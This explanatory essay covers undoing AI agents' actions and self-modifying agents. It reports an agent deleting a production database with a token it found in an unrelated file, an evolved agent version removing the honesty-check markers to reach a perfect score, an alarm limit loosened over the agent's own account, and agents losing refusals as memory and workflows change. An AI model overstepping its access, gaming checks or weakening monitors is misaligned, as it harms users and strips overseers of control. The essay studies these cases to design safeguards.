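An engineer can restore the online shop's three settings in minutes by entering the old values. This is a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state. The bank has already recorded the payments of customers who got no order, so the shop refunds them with a second payment. This is a compensating action, which offsets the effect of an earlier action that nobody can erase. An effect is irreversible if neither method works. For example, when the agent in the Carnegie Mellon study exported 45,000 customer records to someone who had tricked it, the financial firm could do nothing to get them back.

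Many actions can be only partly undone. *POLAR* (2026), a method for assessing an agent's tool calls, sorts the calls into five classes and scores how much of each call's effect a later action could undo. The examples here are from the shop.

| Class | Example | Recoverability score |
|---|---|---|
| Has an exact inverse | Raising the retry limit | Full |
| Reversible within a limit | Deleting a file that stays in a recycle bin for 48 hours | Full while the limit holds, then zero |
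| Compensable | Charging a card | Reduced by a share for what the refund can't restore |
| Uses something up | Erasing the only copy of a table | Zero |
| Affects the outside world | Emailing every customer | Zero |

### Why several systems are harder to undo than one

People keep working after a bad change, and their work may depend on it. Suppose the shop's agent enters a wrong tax rate at 09:00, and customers place 3,000 orders before somebody notices at 17:00. Restoring the database to the 09:00 copy would remove the wrong tax rate but also lose the 3,000 orders. It would be better to keep the orders and correct the tax on each one, but that takes thousands of compensating actions. A rollback three minutes after the change would have lost about 19 orders.

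Restoring one system to an earlier state can also require rolling back others. Suppose the database, payment and dispatch systems back up their data at different times, and a fault damages the database at 15:10.

1. Engineers restore the database to its 15:00 copy.
2. At 15:05, the database had sent payment a new order. The restored database has no record of it, so the engineers restore payment to its last copy before that message, from 14:50.
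3. At 14:55, payment had sent dispatch an instruction to ship a parcel. Payment now has no record of that instruction, so dispatch goes back to 14:40.
4. At 14:45, dispatch had sent the database a notice that a product was out of stock. The database's 15:00 copy contains this notice, but dispatch no longer has any record of sending it. The next older copy of the database is from 14:00.

The shop expected to lose ten minutes of work but has lost 70. Going back to 14:00 may also force the payment and dispatch systems to go back further. Brian Randell called this the domino effect in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975). Engineers can avoid it by saving all three systems at one agreed moment, so that the copies match. But a company can do this only with systems it controls, and a bank won't return its records to 14:50 at a shop's request.

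Messages and payments that have left the company cause a related difficulty, known in crash recovery research as the output commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy et al., 2002) explains that the outside world can't roll back, so before a system sends a message, it has to make sure it will never need to return to a state from before the message. To guard against a crash, it only has to save enough information to rebuild the state from which it sent the message. A wrong decision is harder to guard against, because the system could recover perfectly and still have emailed the wrong price to 10,000 customers. The company could hold its emails for an hour in case somebody finds a mistake, but it has to send them eventually.

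Finally, the backups may fail too. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of a competition show (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The backup system had also failed, so the editors had to re-edit the season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

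A working backup can also be too recent. Railway, a company that hosts databases and other software, offers daily backups that it keeps for six days and weekly ones that it keeps for a month. If the shop used both and noticed its wrong tax rate after ten days, every daily copy would contain the error. The newest clean copy would be a weekly one from up to seven days before the mistake, so restoring it would erase 10 to 17 days of work. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on one plan can restore their live database only to points within the past seven days.

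### Sagas and compensating actions that fail

In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to organise compensation for long database operations, which would block everyone else if they locked all their data until the end. A saga divides such an operation into steps that take effect one at a time and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

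| Step in an order | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the item | Release it |
| 2. Charge the card | Refund the customer |
| 3. Book a courier | Cancel the booking |
| 4. Email a confirmation | Email a correction |

If the courier has no vans and step 3 fails, the shop refunds the customer and then releases the item. This doesn't put everything back as it was. The customer will see a charge and a refund on their statement, and somebody else may have found the item out of stock in the meantime and bought it elsewhere.

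The refund may fail as well if the customer has closed the account behind the card, leaving the shop with money for an order it can't deliver. The software can try again or pay another way, such as by bank transfer, but eventually it needs to hand the case to a person. Garcia-Molina and Salem also saw manual intervention as one answer when a compensating action can't finish.

The order of the steps matters too. The confirmation email comes last because nobody can unsend it. The shop could improve the saga by booking the courier before charging the card, so a courier failure would never require a refund.

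A large coordinated change may need many compensating actions, and the chance that all of them work falls quickly. If 50 actions each succeed 99% of the time, independently of each other, they all succeed with probability

0.99^50 ≈ 60%.

| Compensating actions | All succeed, one attempt each | All succeed, one retry allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 200 | 13% | 98% |
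| 10,000 | Practically zero | 37% |

The last column assumes that a retry has the same 99% chance of success whatever made the first attempt fail. That is reasonable for a temporary network fault but not for a closed account. If all 50 actions are refunds through one payment provider, their failures won't be independent either. They could all succeed on 99% of days and all fail on the rest.

An incomplete undo can be worse than none, because it leaves a mix of old and new that nobody planned. If an AI manager reverses 49 of 50 changes, the company is in much the same position as if someone had stopped the AI halfway through making them.

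### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

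The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is where Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, stores a database. It searched for a token that would allow this and found the token for managing web domains in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single command, which Railway's software carried out at once without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

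The backups visible to Crane also disappeared. Railway's documentation included a warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but he hadn't known this. The most recent backup he could still use was three months old.

Crane writes that every Railway token could do everything. Railway's reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Both points seem fair. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion, but most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, and Crane also wanted to limit what it can do there.

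On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane put the old backup into service and spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The billing system was still charging new customers who were missing from the restored database. He expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix.

Several accounts, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, report a 30-hour outage. Crane used a similar figure for his wait to hear from Railway whether it could recover the data. More than 30 hours had passed without an answer when he wrote his post, and by then his customers were working again with the old backup. They had lost the service for less than about 30 hours, but they were missing three months of records for longer.

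The accounts also differ on what PocketOS lost in the end. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, calls the loss of the three months of data permanent. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, records "significant data loss". Both match Crane's first post, but neither mentions his announcement on Monday 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data".

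PocketOS probably got back everything that was in the database on Friday afternoon. Railway has an interest in saying so, but Crane, who had been furious with the company and had contacted lawyers, confirmed that the data was back. But any bookings that the rental businesses entered in the old database on Saturday and Sunday were also valid, and somebody would have had to merge them with the recovered records.

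Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as fires or hardware failures, even for customers who haven't set up their own backups. He also says the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane couldn't restore the data himself, and for at least 30 hours he didn't know whether anyone could. Backups that customers don't know about and can't use are a poor basis for deciding what an agent may delete.

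Other Railway customers seem to have had less success recovering lost data. In *Database Recovery*, persone950 asked on the company's forum for help with a live database deleted by mistake. An automated reply said that Railway doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had accidentally erased the tables inside a database and cited the PocketOS recovery as a precedent. A reply said that Railway could do nothing without backups. These are two forum threads, and Railway may have helped later.

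Railway has since changed the command the agent used so that deleted volumes and their backups stay recoverable for 48 hours. Its website already had such a recovery window, but deletions through the programming interface, which agents are more likely to use, had none and were apparently irreversible. A company that lists which actions its agents can undo therefore has to check each route separately and update the list when a supplier makes changes.

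### Undo systems built for agents

If people can reliably undo an agent's actions, they could let it act first and check the result afterwards. Patil and colleagues (2024) built a prototype around this idea in *GoEX*. Their system tries to prepare a way to undo each action. It can hold database changes in a transaction until the user confirms or cancels them, and it can keep earlier versions of files. For an outside web service, it needs a second command that reverses the first, which a language model can help to write. When an action can't be undone, the system restricts the agent's permissions to limit the possible damage.

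*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) is a group of agents that repair cloud services during outages. The agents treat each attempted repair as a transaction. If it leaves the service in a worse state than before, they undo it and try something else. On two collections of simulated outages, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents.

STRATUS directly addresses Hochstein's fear that an agent will try one repair after another and leave people with a worse problem. It works only if the agents can accurately measure whether the service has got worse, every command they use has a working undo, and no one else changes the same systems in the meantime. The last condition would be hard to meet at a company with several AI managers.

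*Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of whatever an agent is about to change before any destructive action, such as overwriting a file or writing to a database. If someone later finds the change harmful, the system restores the copy. This protection is simple and useful, but it has two weaknesses. The system must recognise the action as destructive, and the copy covers only the resource that the agent changed directly, so restoring it alone can set off the domino effect. *Parallax* also concedes that the method can't guarantee to reverse effects outside the system, and it recommends human approval for those.

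*MMLA* (2026), which covers agents that learn while in use, separates the two kinds of action more strictly. An experimental version of an agent may only make proposals in an isolated environment, and an independently governed program decides whether to carry out any action with outside effects. The experiment must also stop if the system cannot restore its full earlier state. The same rule would suit an AI manager. A company could require a successful test of the restore before a large change begins, so that it doesn't discover during the change that the backup system has failed.

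*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and permissions over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works provide a rollback mechanism. The share might be higher among commercial products, where saved checkpoints are common. But rolling back an agent can also cause new harm, because it erases the agent's record of what it has already done.

### Blind retries

A blind retry occurs when a system repeats an action without checking whether the first attempt worked. The hospital's purchasing agent would make one if it reordered supplies after its connection returned. In Eurasia Review's full version of this hypothetical case, a staff member phones the supplier during the outage and learns that the boxes are already on a truck. The agent's saved record still reads "awaiting confirmation" because nobody entered the result of the call.

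After a large outage, a company may have many such orders. Suppose 500 have no confirmation, but suppliers received 300 of them. If an agent resends all 500, it creates 300 duplicates, and if it assumes they all arrived, 200 will never be filled. It can avoid both mistakes only by asking the suppliers what they received.

Unique order numbers let suppliers ignore repeated orders, but an agent can make them ineffective. *Always-On Agents* points out that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint tends to write a slightly different request the second time. If the agent also creates a new order number, the supplier will treat the request as a new order. The company should therefore assign the number to the task and store it outside the agent before the first attempt. After the agent is restored, the software can give it the recorded result of any action that already went through, so that nothing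 is sent twice.

Rolling back an agent can also restore permissions that it has already used or lost. For example, a manager might approve one payment, which the agent then makes. If an engineer later restores the agent to a checkpoint from between the approval and the payment, the agent again holds an approval that looks unused. A permission that somebody has withdrawn since the checkpoint could return too. The company can prevent this by keeping approvals in a system that the rollback doesn't affect.

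Even well-designed numbers stop working once recipients delete them. A supplier that keeps order numbers for 24 hours might not recognise a repeated order after an outage as long as Microsoft's in November 2026.

Eurasia Review suggests a test that a customer could demand before buying an agent. The vendor simulates a sequence in which the supplier accepts an order without sending a confirmation, an employee checks the order through another channel, and the agent then reconnects. The agent passes if the result is exactly one authorised purchase. The test is inexpensive and covers a case that a demonstration with a working network would miss.

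### A theorem about irreversible harm

Researchers who study undo usually ask how many actions people can reverse, while Nagaraj and Lee study what happens to the actions that can't be reversed. In their model, a company can spend money to review more of its agents' actions, make more of their effects reversible, or make it impossible for the agents to take a class of actions.

Their theorem says that without prevention, no amount of review or reversibility can reduce expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, below

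*θ* × min(1, *p* / (1 − *τ*)).

Here *p* is the chance that one episode of agent activity includes an irreversible disaster, under the worst scenario the company considers. *θ* is the smallest loss such a disaster can cause. *τ* sets the cutoff for the worst episodes, so *τ* = 0.99 means the worst 1%.

In their illustrative figures, a disaster costs at least $50,000 and occurs in about 0.59% of episodes. Disasters therefore make up about 59% of the worst 1% of episodes. Even if every other loss were zero, the average loss over that 1% would be at least 59% of $50,000, or about $30,000. A company that tolerates an average of only $2,500 can't meet that limit through better review or rollback. It would have to reduce the disaster rate to 0.05% or less, about a twelfth of the original rate.

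The proof depends on four assumptions.

- Losses add up, and each control reduces an ordinary loss by a predictable proportion.
- With enough review or reversibility, ordinary losses shrink towards zero.
- Only prevention reduces irreversible losses. Review and reversibility have no effect on them.
- The company judges its risk by expected shortfall and considers a finite list of adverse scenarios.

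The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption. For reversibility, the assumption is true by definition, since nobody can roll back an irreversible effect. For review, it depends on timing. A person who must approve the action first can stop it, but a supervisor who has nine seconds, or someone who inspects the log the next morning, can't reduce the harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation, earlier in the same chapter, review can block irreversible actions and makes them less likely, while reversibility makes no difference.

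The theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on later correction, but it shouldn't count against prior review. Nagaraj and Lee seem to agree, since one of the preventive measures they recommend is to send irreversible actions through a separately authorised path outside the agent. A required human approval would fit that description.

In the simulation, imperfect review alone couldn't bring the rate of irreversible disasters below about 6.6 per 10,000 sessions, which would be about 660 disasters a year for a company with a million sessions. The parameters are invented, but a small failure rate at a high volume is a real concern for any company that relies on tired reviewers.

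### Do delayed deletion and separate backups solve the problem?

The fifth premise in the argument for prior review is that some effects cannot be undone. Critics can reply that most of these effects result from engineers' design choices. For example, deletion is irreversible only if the system erases data immediately and keeps no other copy, and a company can change both practices. Abdelwahab describes Railway's philosophy as one in which "every action is undo-able".

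The PocketOS incident supports the critics. People called the data loss irreversible for three days, but the data was recovered. Lemkin's data at Replit was also recovered, after the agent had told him that it couldn't be. If the delete command had come with a 48-hour window for undoing it, Crane could have restored his database within minutes of noticing the deletion, and few people outside the company would have heard of it. Such a window doesn't require anyone to understand the agent or to stay alert through hundreds of requests.

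Under the earlier formula, with the first set of invented figures, review was worth $150 per change. If delayed deletion lets the company recover from 95% of harmful deletions, only 5% of the irreparable loss remains, so reviewing a deletion beforehand is worth $7.50. Ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs more than that, so the critics are right that a company with good undo can let agents delete many things without asking.

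Delayed deletion helps only if somebody notices the loss in time, and the shop might not miss a table it uses once a quarter until long after 48 hours. The delay also may not cover every way of destroying data. For example, a window for deleted volumes wouldn't help if an agent erased the tables inside a database, because the volume would still be in place. An agent that can empty the recycle bin or shorten the window can also remove the protection, much as the shop's agent relaxed the alarm. Changing the window or the separate backups must therefore require credentials that the agent doesn't have and can't find.

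Sometimes a company also needs to remove data at once. If the shop has published its customers' addresses by mistake, it can't leave them online for two days. The software can hide the file immediately and erase it later, but until then an intruder could steal the hidden copy, and privacy law may require the shop to erase it.

Neither measure helps with effects outside the company's systems. A person who has received private data can keep a copy. Money sent to a fraudster may be gone within the hour. Drivers, nurses and machines may act on an instruction before anyone withdraws it. If a hospital gave a patient the wrong dose because of a changed record, restoring the record would not help the patient. Lost time can't be recovered either. Railway recovered the bookings, but the rental businesses still had to work without them on Saturday morning.

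Companies can make some outside effects easier to reverse by agreeing on terms in advance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two users whose agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Banks and card companies already reverse some payments. But while a payment can still be reversed, the seller can't safely spend the money or ship the goods, so reversible deals take longer to complete.

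According to the same work, easy rollback may lead people to watch their agents less carefully, because whoever operates the rollback then bears the consequences of the agents' mistakes. People or AI systems also have to examine the rollback requests. If many agents fail at once, the requests will arrive together, and a company that avoided a queue by skipping prior review could face one for rollbacks instead.

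Some of an AI agent's actions cannot be undone, but fewer than the PocketOS headlines suggested. Deleting a database can sometimes be reversed. Disclosing its contents cannot, and neither can actions that affect other people through messages, money or machines, once those people have relied on what they received. An agent can cause these irreversible effects without running any command that looks destructive.

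## AI systems that change themselves

An AI system modifies itself when it changes something that determines its own later behaviour: its memory, instructions, tools, permissions, code or trained weights. The weights are the numbers inside a model that developers set by training it. The rest is text, software and settings, which an agent can often edit with the same tools it uses for its work. Even after engineers have undone an agent's changes to other systems, the agent itself may still differ from the one the company approved.

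The table uses the online shop to compare the main kinds. It includes monitoring, although an alarm is not strictly part of the agent.

| What changes | Example | How fast | Who would notice | Can the shop restore the old version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | The agent saves a note that customers who get refunds leave good ratings | Seconds | Probably nobody, unless somebody reads the notes | Yes, if it keeps earlier copies, but it loses whatever else the agent has learned since |
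| Tools and code around the model | The agent writes a script that deletes old tables and keeps it for later | Minutes | A code reviewer, if the script goes through review | Usually, from the code's history |
| Permissions and monitoring | The agent gives itself access to payments, or relaxes an alarm | Seconds | An administrator who reads the log of such changes | The setting, yes, but not always what happened in the meantime |
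| Trained weights, or a successor model | The agent trains a new model on records of its own work | Hours to months | The people who run and pay for the training | Yes, if they kept the old weights |

People are most likely to overlook changes to memory, because a useful agent writes to its memory all day. Some of these notes make the agent safer. For example, after the shop's outage, a note that the retry limit depends on the database's capacity would make the agent less likely to cause another outage.

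### A borderline case

In an invented case, a shop tells an agent to reduce false alarms. One alarm alerts an engineer when any account changes more than 20 settings in an hour. It went off 30 times last month, each time because of a harmless nightly job. The agent raises the limit to 200, and the false alarms stop. But the alarm also covers the agent's own account, so it can now change up to 200 settings in an hour without alerting anyone.

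On a strict reading, the agent did not modify itself. Its memory, instructions, tools and permissions have not changed, and it would make the same decisions tomorrow. It also did what the shop asked, and nothing suggests it was trying to avoid supervision.

The engineers who approved the agent may have relied on the alarm to alert somebody after 20 changes if the agent got out of control. If so, the higher limit undermines their approval as much as new instructions would. A company should therefore write down everything its approval relied on, including alarms and limits, and require a fresh approval when any of it changes, so that it doesn't have to decide where the agent ends and its surroundings begin.

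### Why an approval can lapse

The main difficulty with self-modification is a short argument.

1. A company approves an agent because one version of it passed certain tests.
2. The agent then changes something that affects its behaviour.
3. Nobody has tested the version that is now running.

Therefore, the approval does not cover the agent that is running.

The new version of the agent may be better or worse than the old one, but the company no longer has evidence either way. Taken literally, the argument is too strict, because the company would have to repeat every test whenever the agent saved a customer's phone number to its memory. The company could instead approve a range of versions, such as the agent with any set of customer details in its memory, if its tests sampled that range. Jenkins and colleagues list several open questions, including when a single certification is enough, who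 may suspend or revoke it, and what evidence would justify a new one after somebody updates the agent or connects it to new tools.

Engineers could test the agent again after every change, but whether this works depends on how long the test takes. To be 95% confident that the agent does harm in fewer than one task in 10,000, they need to see it complete about 30,000 tasks without harm. If each task takes a minute and they run 100 at a time, the test takes five hours.

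Suppose each new version goes live at once, its test starts at the same moment, and every version passes. If a test takes *T* hours and the agent changes every *D* hours, the company is running a tested version for this share of the time:

1 − *T* / *D*, or zero if *D* is smaller than *T*.

| Interval between changes | Share of time with a tested version | Newer versions by the time the result arrives |
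|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 99% | 0 |
| 1 day | 79% | 0 |
| 6 hours | 17% | 0 |
| 1 hour | 0% | About 5 |
| 2 minutes | 0% | About 150 |

An agent that saves a note after every customer conversation could easily change every two minutes. Retesting works well for monthly model releases, but it is too slow to repeat after every change to an agent's memory.

The company can solve this by holding back each change until it has passed its tests. The running version has then always been tested, and the agent can still change almost five times a day. The company could hold notes until the evening and test the whole day's collection together. This is a good answer, but anyone who gives it agrees that changes should be checked before they take effect, with a test replacing the human reviewer.

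### From proof to test scores

If every change came with a proof that it was an improvement, retesting would be unnecessary. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed such a system in theory. Its first program works on a task and also searches for proofs about its own code. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, what is known about the environment, and the goal. A typical goal is to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life,

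*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r* is the reward at each step, *t* is the present and *T* is the last step. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. But it must first prove that making this rewrite now gives a higher *u* than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes is also better than waiting.

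Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement, even with unlimited computing power. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A proof can also mislead if its axioms are wrong or incomplete. If the goal counted the shop's cloud bill but not its lost sales, the machine might well prove that a slower alarm was an improvement.

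In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used test scores instead of proof to judge whether a change improved an agent. They consider proof impossible in practice, because even the effect of adding one tool depends on the task and on how the agent's model was trained. They started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files, then ran the process for 80 iterations.

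1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions with high scores and few descendants, but any version without a perfect score has a chance.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which creates a new version.
4. The program tests the new version on 10 programming tasks, and on up to 200 if it does well. It archives every version that can still edit code.

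The tools and working methods around the underlying model changed, but its weights did not. The share of tasks solved still rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, with a new version appearing roughly every four hours.

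Much of the gain came from the agent getting better at improving itself. When the original agent wrote all the changes, the best SWE-bench score was 39%. The best score was even lower, at 23%, when each new version had to build on the latest working one instead of any version in the archive. About half of the new versions had lost the basic ability to edit code, which did little harm because the experiment could return to any earlier version. An AI manager that changed its live version this way would often break itself.

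The improvements were also less general than one might infer from the headline scores. When the researchers ran both agents with a newer Claude model, the best SWE-bench version scored 59.5% and the original scored 19%. But the best Polyglot version, which had evolved with an OpenAI model, scored only about one percentage point higher than the original with either of two Claude models.

### The version that removed the markers

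In another run, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to stop agents from making false claims about their work. An agent sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the software add special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. A version could score up to 2 points for using real tools and not imitating their output.

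One version scored 1.67 without cheating. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes to the original agent. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. This kept the check from detecting false claims but did not solve the problem of the agent making them.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, because agents cheated more often when they could see it. One version still got around the check, which relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. This required no intent to deceive, since the method rewards whatever raises the score. The archive preserved the exact edit, so the trick was easy to see afterwards. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues report no sign of malicious behaviour.

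The episode also reveals a weakness in retesting. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of harmful versions, and a long search produces 100 harmful versions. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of these versions passes is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

If a company lets an agent keep trying until a version passes, the test is therefore much weaker than the 5% suggests. The company can limit the number of attempts, and it can keep a second set of tests that it uses only once, on the version it intends to install.

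The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the program that chose and archived its versions. Other systems can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. A company that tested such an agent between tasks would miss versions that existed only during a task.

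### Agents that became less safe as they learned

An agent can also become less safe when nobody is attacking it and it isn't cheating on a test. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked for it in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

In two of the experiments, researchers asked an agent to write harmful code before and after it changed. In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and saved the strategies it learned. In the workflow experiment, software spent 20 rounds looking for the sequence of steps that solved the most programming problems.

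| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Successful harmful requests before | Successful harmful requests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The weights stayed the same in both experiments, so a company can't assume that an agent will behave as before just because it still runs on the same model. A reviewer would probably have approved the new workflow, which wrote three answers and picked the best. But when the request was harmful, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer. In one case it picked a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

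Models that trained on tasks they had set themselves also gradually became less safe, but changes through memory could be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. Between those tests, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. A company that tested the agent at round 50 would have got a good result that no longer held by round 60.

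The researchers also gave seven models a record of past actions and the feedback on them, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models chose an action that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. One model told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the records, no model did anything unsafe. But the researchers wrote the records themselves, so the 60% figure doesn't show how often an agent's real experience would mislead it.

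The results for tools are harder to interpret. Eight models each created a tool for a harmless task and then met a riskier task where they could reuse it. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of the 25 cases. The researchers had no earlier measurement to compare this with, so the result is evidence that agents write and use insecure tools, but not that self-modification made them less safe. Agents were also bad at rejecting other people's tools. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of these projects. It rejected 69% when instructed to check for safety first.

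Simple remedies for the other kinds of change helped less. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, it refused 66.9% of harmful requests, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training after a model had trained itself restored only part of the safety it had lost.

The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and an agent that is more willing to write malicious code isn't necessarily more careless with a database. Still, the study is good evidence that a change that improves an agent's work can also change its other behaviour. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists self-evolving agents among the field's open problems.

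### AI systems that help build their successors

Building a successor model is the slowest kind of self-modification, though it may not count as self-modification because the old model stays unchanged. AI companies usually measure models on public tests. In one of these, a model has to reproduce a published study from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on this test rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. But Anthropic acknowledges that such tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

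In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work. It was not fully autonomous in any area. Full autonomy would mean finding a problem, solving it and deploying the solution without a person.

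These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. They also measure who does the work rather than its speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

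A rule called Amdahl's law explains how AI can do so much of the work without doubling the pace. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 10) ≈ 1.8

times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. In this example, the human half now takes about 91% of the total time, so anyone who wants to go faster will look there first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic cites the same law and says that human code review has become its bottleneck. The commercial pressure is therefore strongest on the step that checks the AI's work.

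Outsiders have few ways to verify any of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February risk report, warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect from staff surveys. It adds that research could speed up substantially before AI can do all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. That would help, especially if the evaluators could rate a sample of the work themselves.

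None of these figures shows an AI system rewriting itself without review. People supervise the work that Claude leads, the result is a separate model, and the company can test that model before using it. Approval could still lapse in a less obvious way if Claude also helps write the tests for its successor, because a single error could then affect both the new model and the evidence that the model is safe.

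### Keeping the controls out of the agent's reach

The simplest safeguard is to run only the version of the agent that the company tested. The company records the model, instructions, tools and permissions used in the test, and software calculates a short code from these files. The software recalculates the code before each start and blocks the agent from starting if the two codes differ. However, the agent will repeat its mistakes until the next version.

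Memory is the hardest part to fix, because an agent that can't remember anything new is much less useful. The shop could let the agent save facts, such as a customer's address, and hold back lessons about how to behave until somebody has tested them. But a fact can also work as a lesson. "This customer got a refund and left five stars" only records what happened, yet one such experience was enough to change the simulated service agent.

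Another safeguard is to let the agent propose changes to itself but not install them. A separate program tests each new version and installs those that pass, and a person approves any change that affects permissions or monitoring. The agent's account must not have permission to edit the agent's configuration, because an instruction not to edit it may fail, as it did with the markers. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems include a part that can't be modified and can evaluate and halt the rest.

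Monitoring needs its own credentials and its own source of information. The hidden check in the marker experiment had only the credentials. Instead of relying on the agent's log, the shop could count changes at the database and the other systems that receive them. It could also test the alarm every night by having a separate program make 21 changes to a dummy setting and confirm that the alarm goes off. In the borderline case, this test would have revealed the higher limit within a day.

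According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitor screened every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those.

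This is strong evidence that a company can check every action of a very large fleet of agents without making people wait long. It doesn't show whether the checks are accurate, because a count of blocked actions leaves out the harmful ones that got through. Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems. If that includes the monitors' code, the monitors' independence from the agents depends on the people who review those changes, and their time is already the bottleneck.

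### Can a company rule out self-modification?

The sixth premise in the argument for prior review is that the agent may alter the safeguards, or itself. Agents have done both in experiments and tests. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled a check on its own honesty, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident altered the system that carried out their commands. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the losses at PocketOS, Replit or AWS came from an agent that had changed itself, so there is little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary business use.

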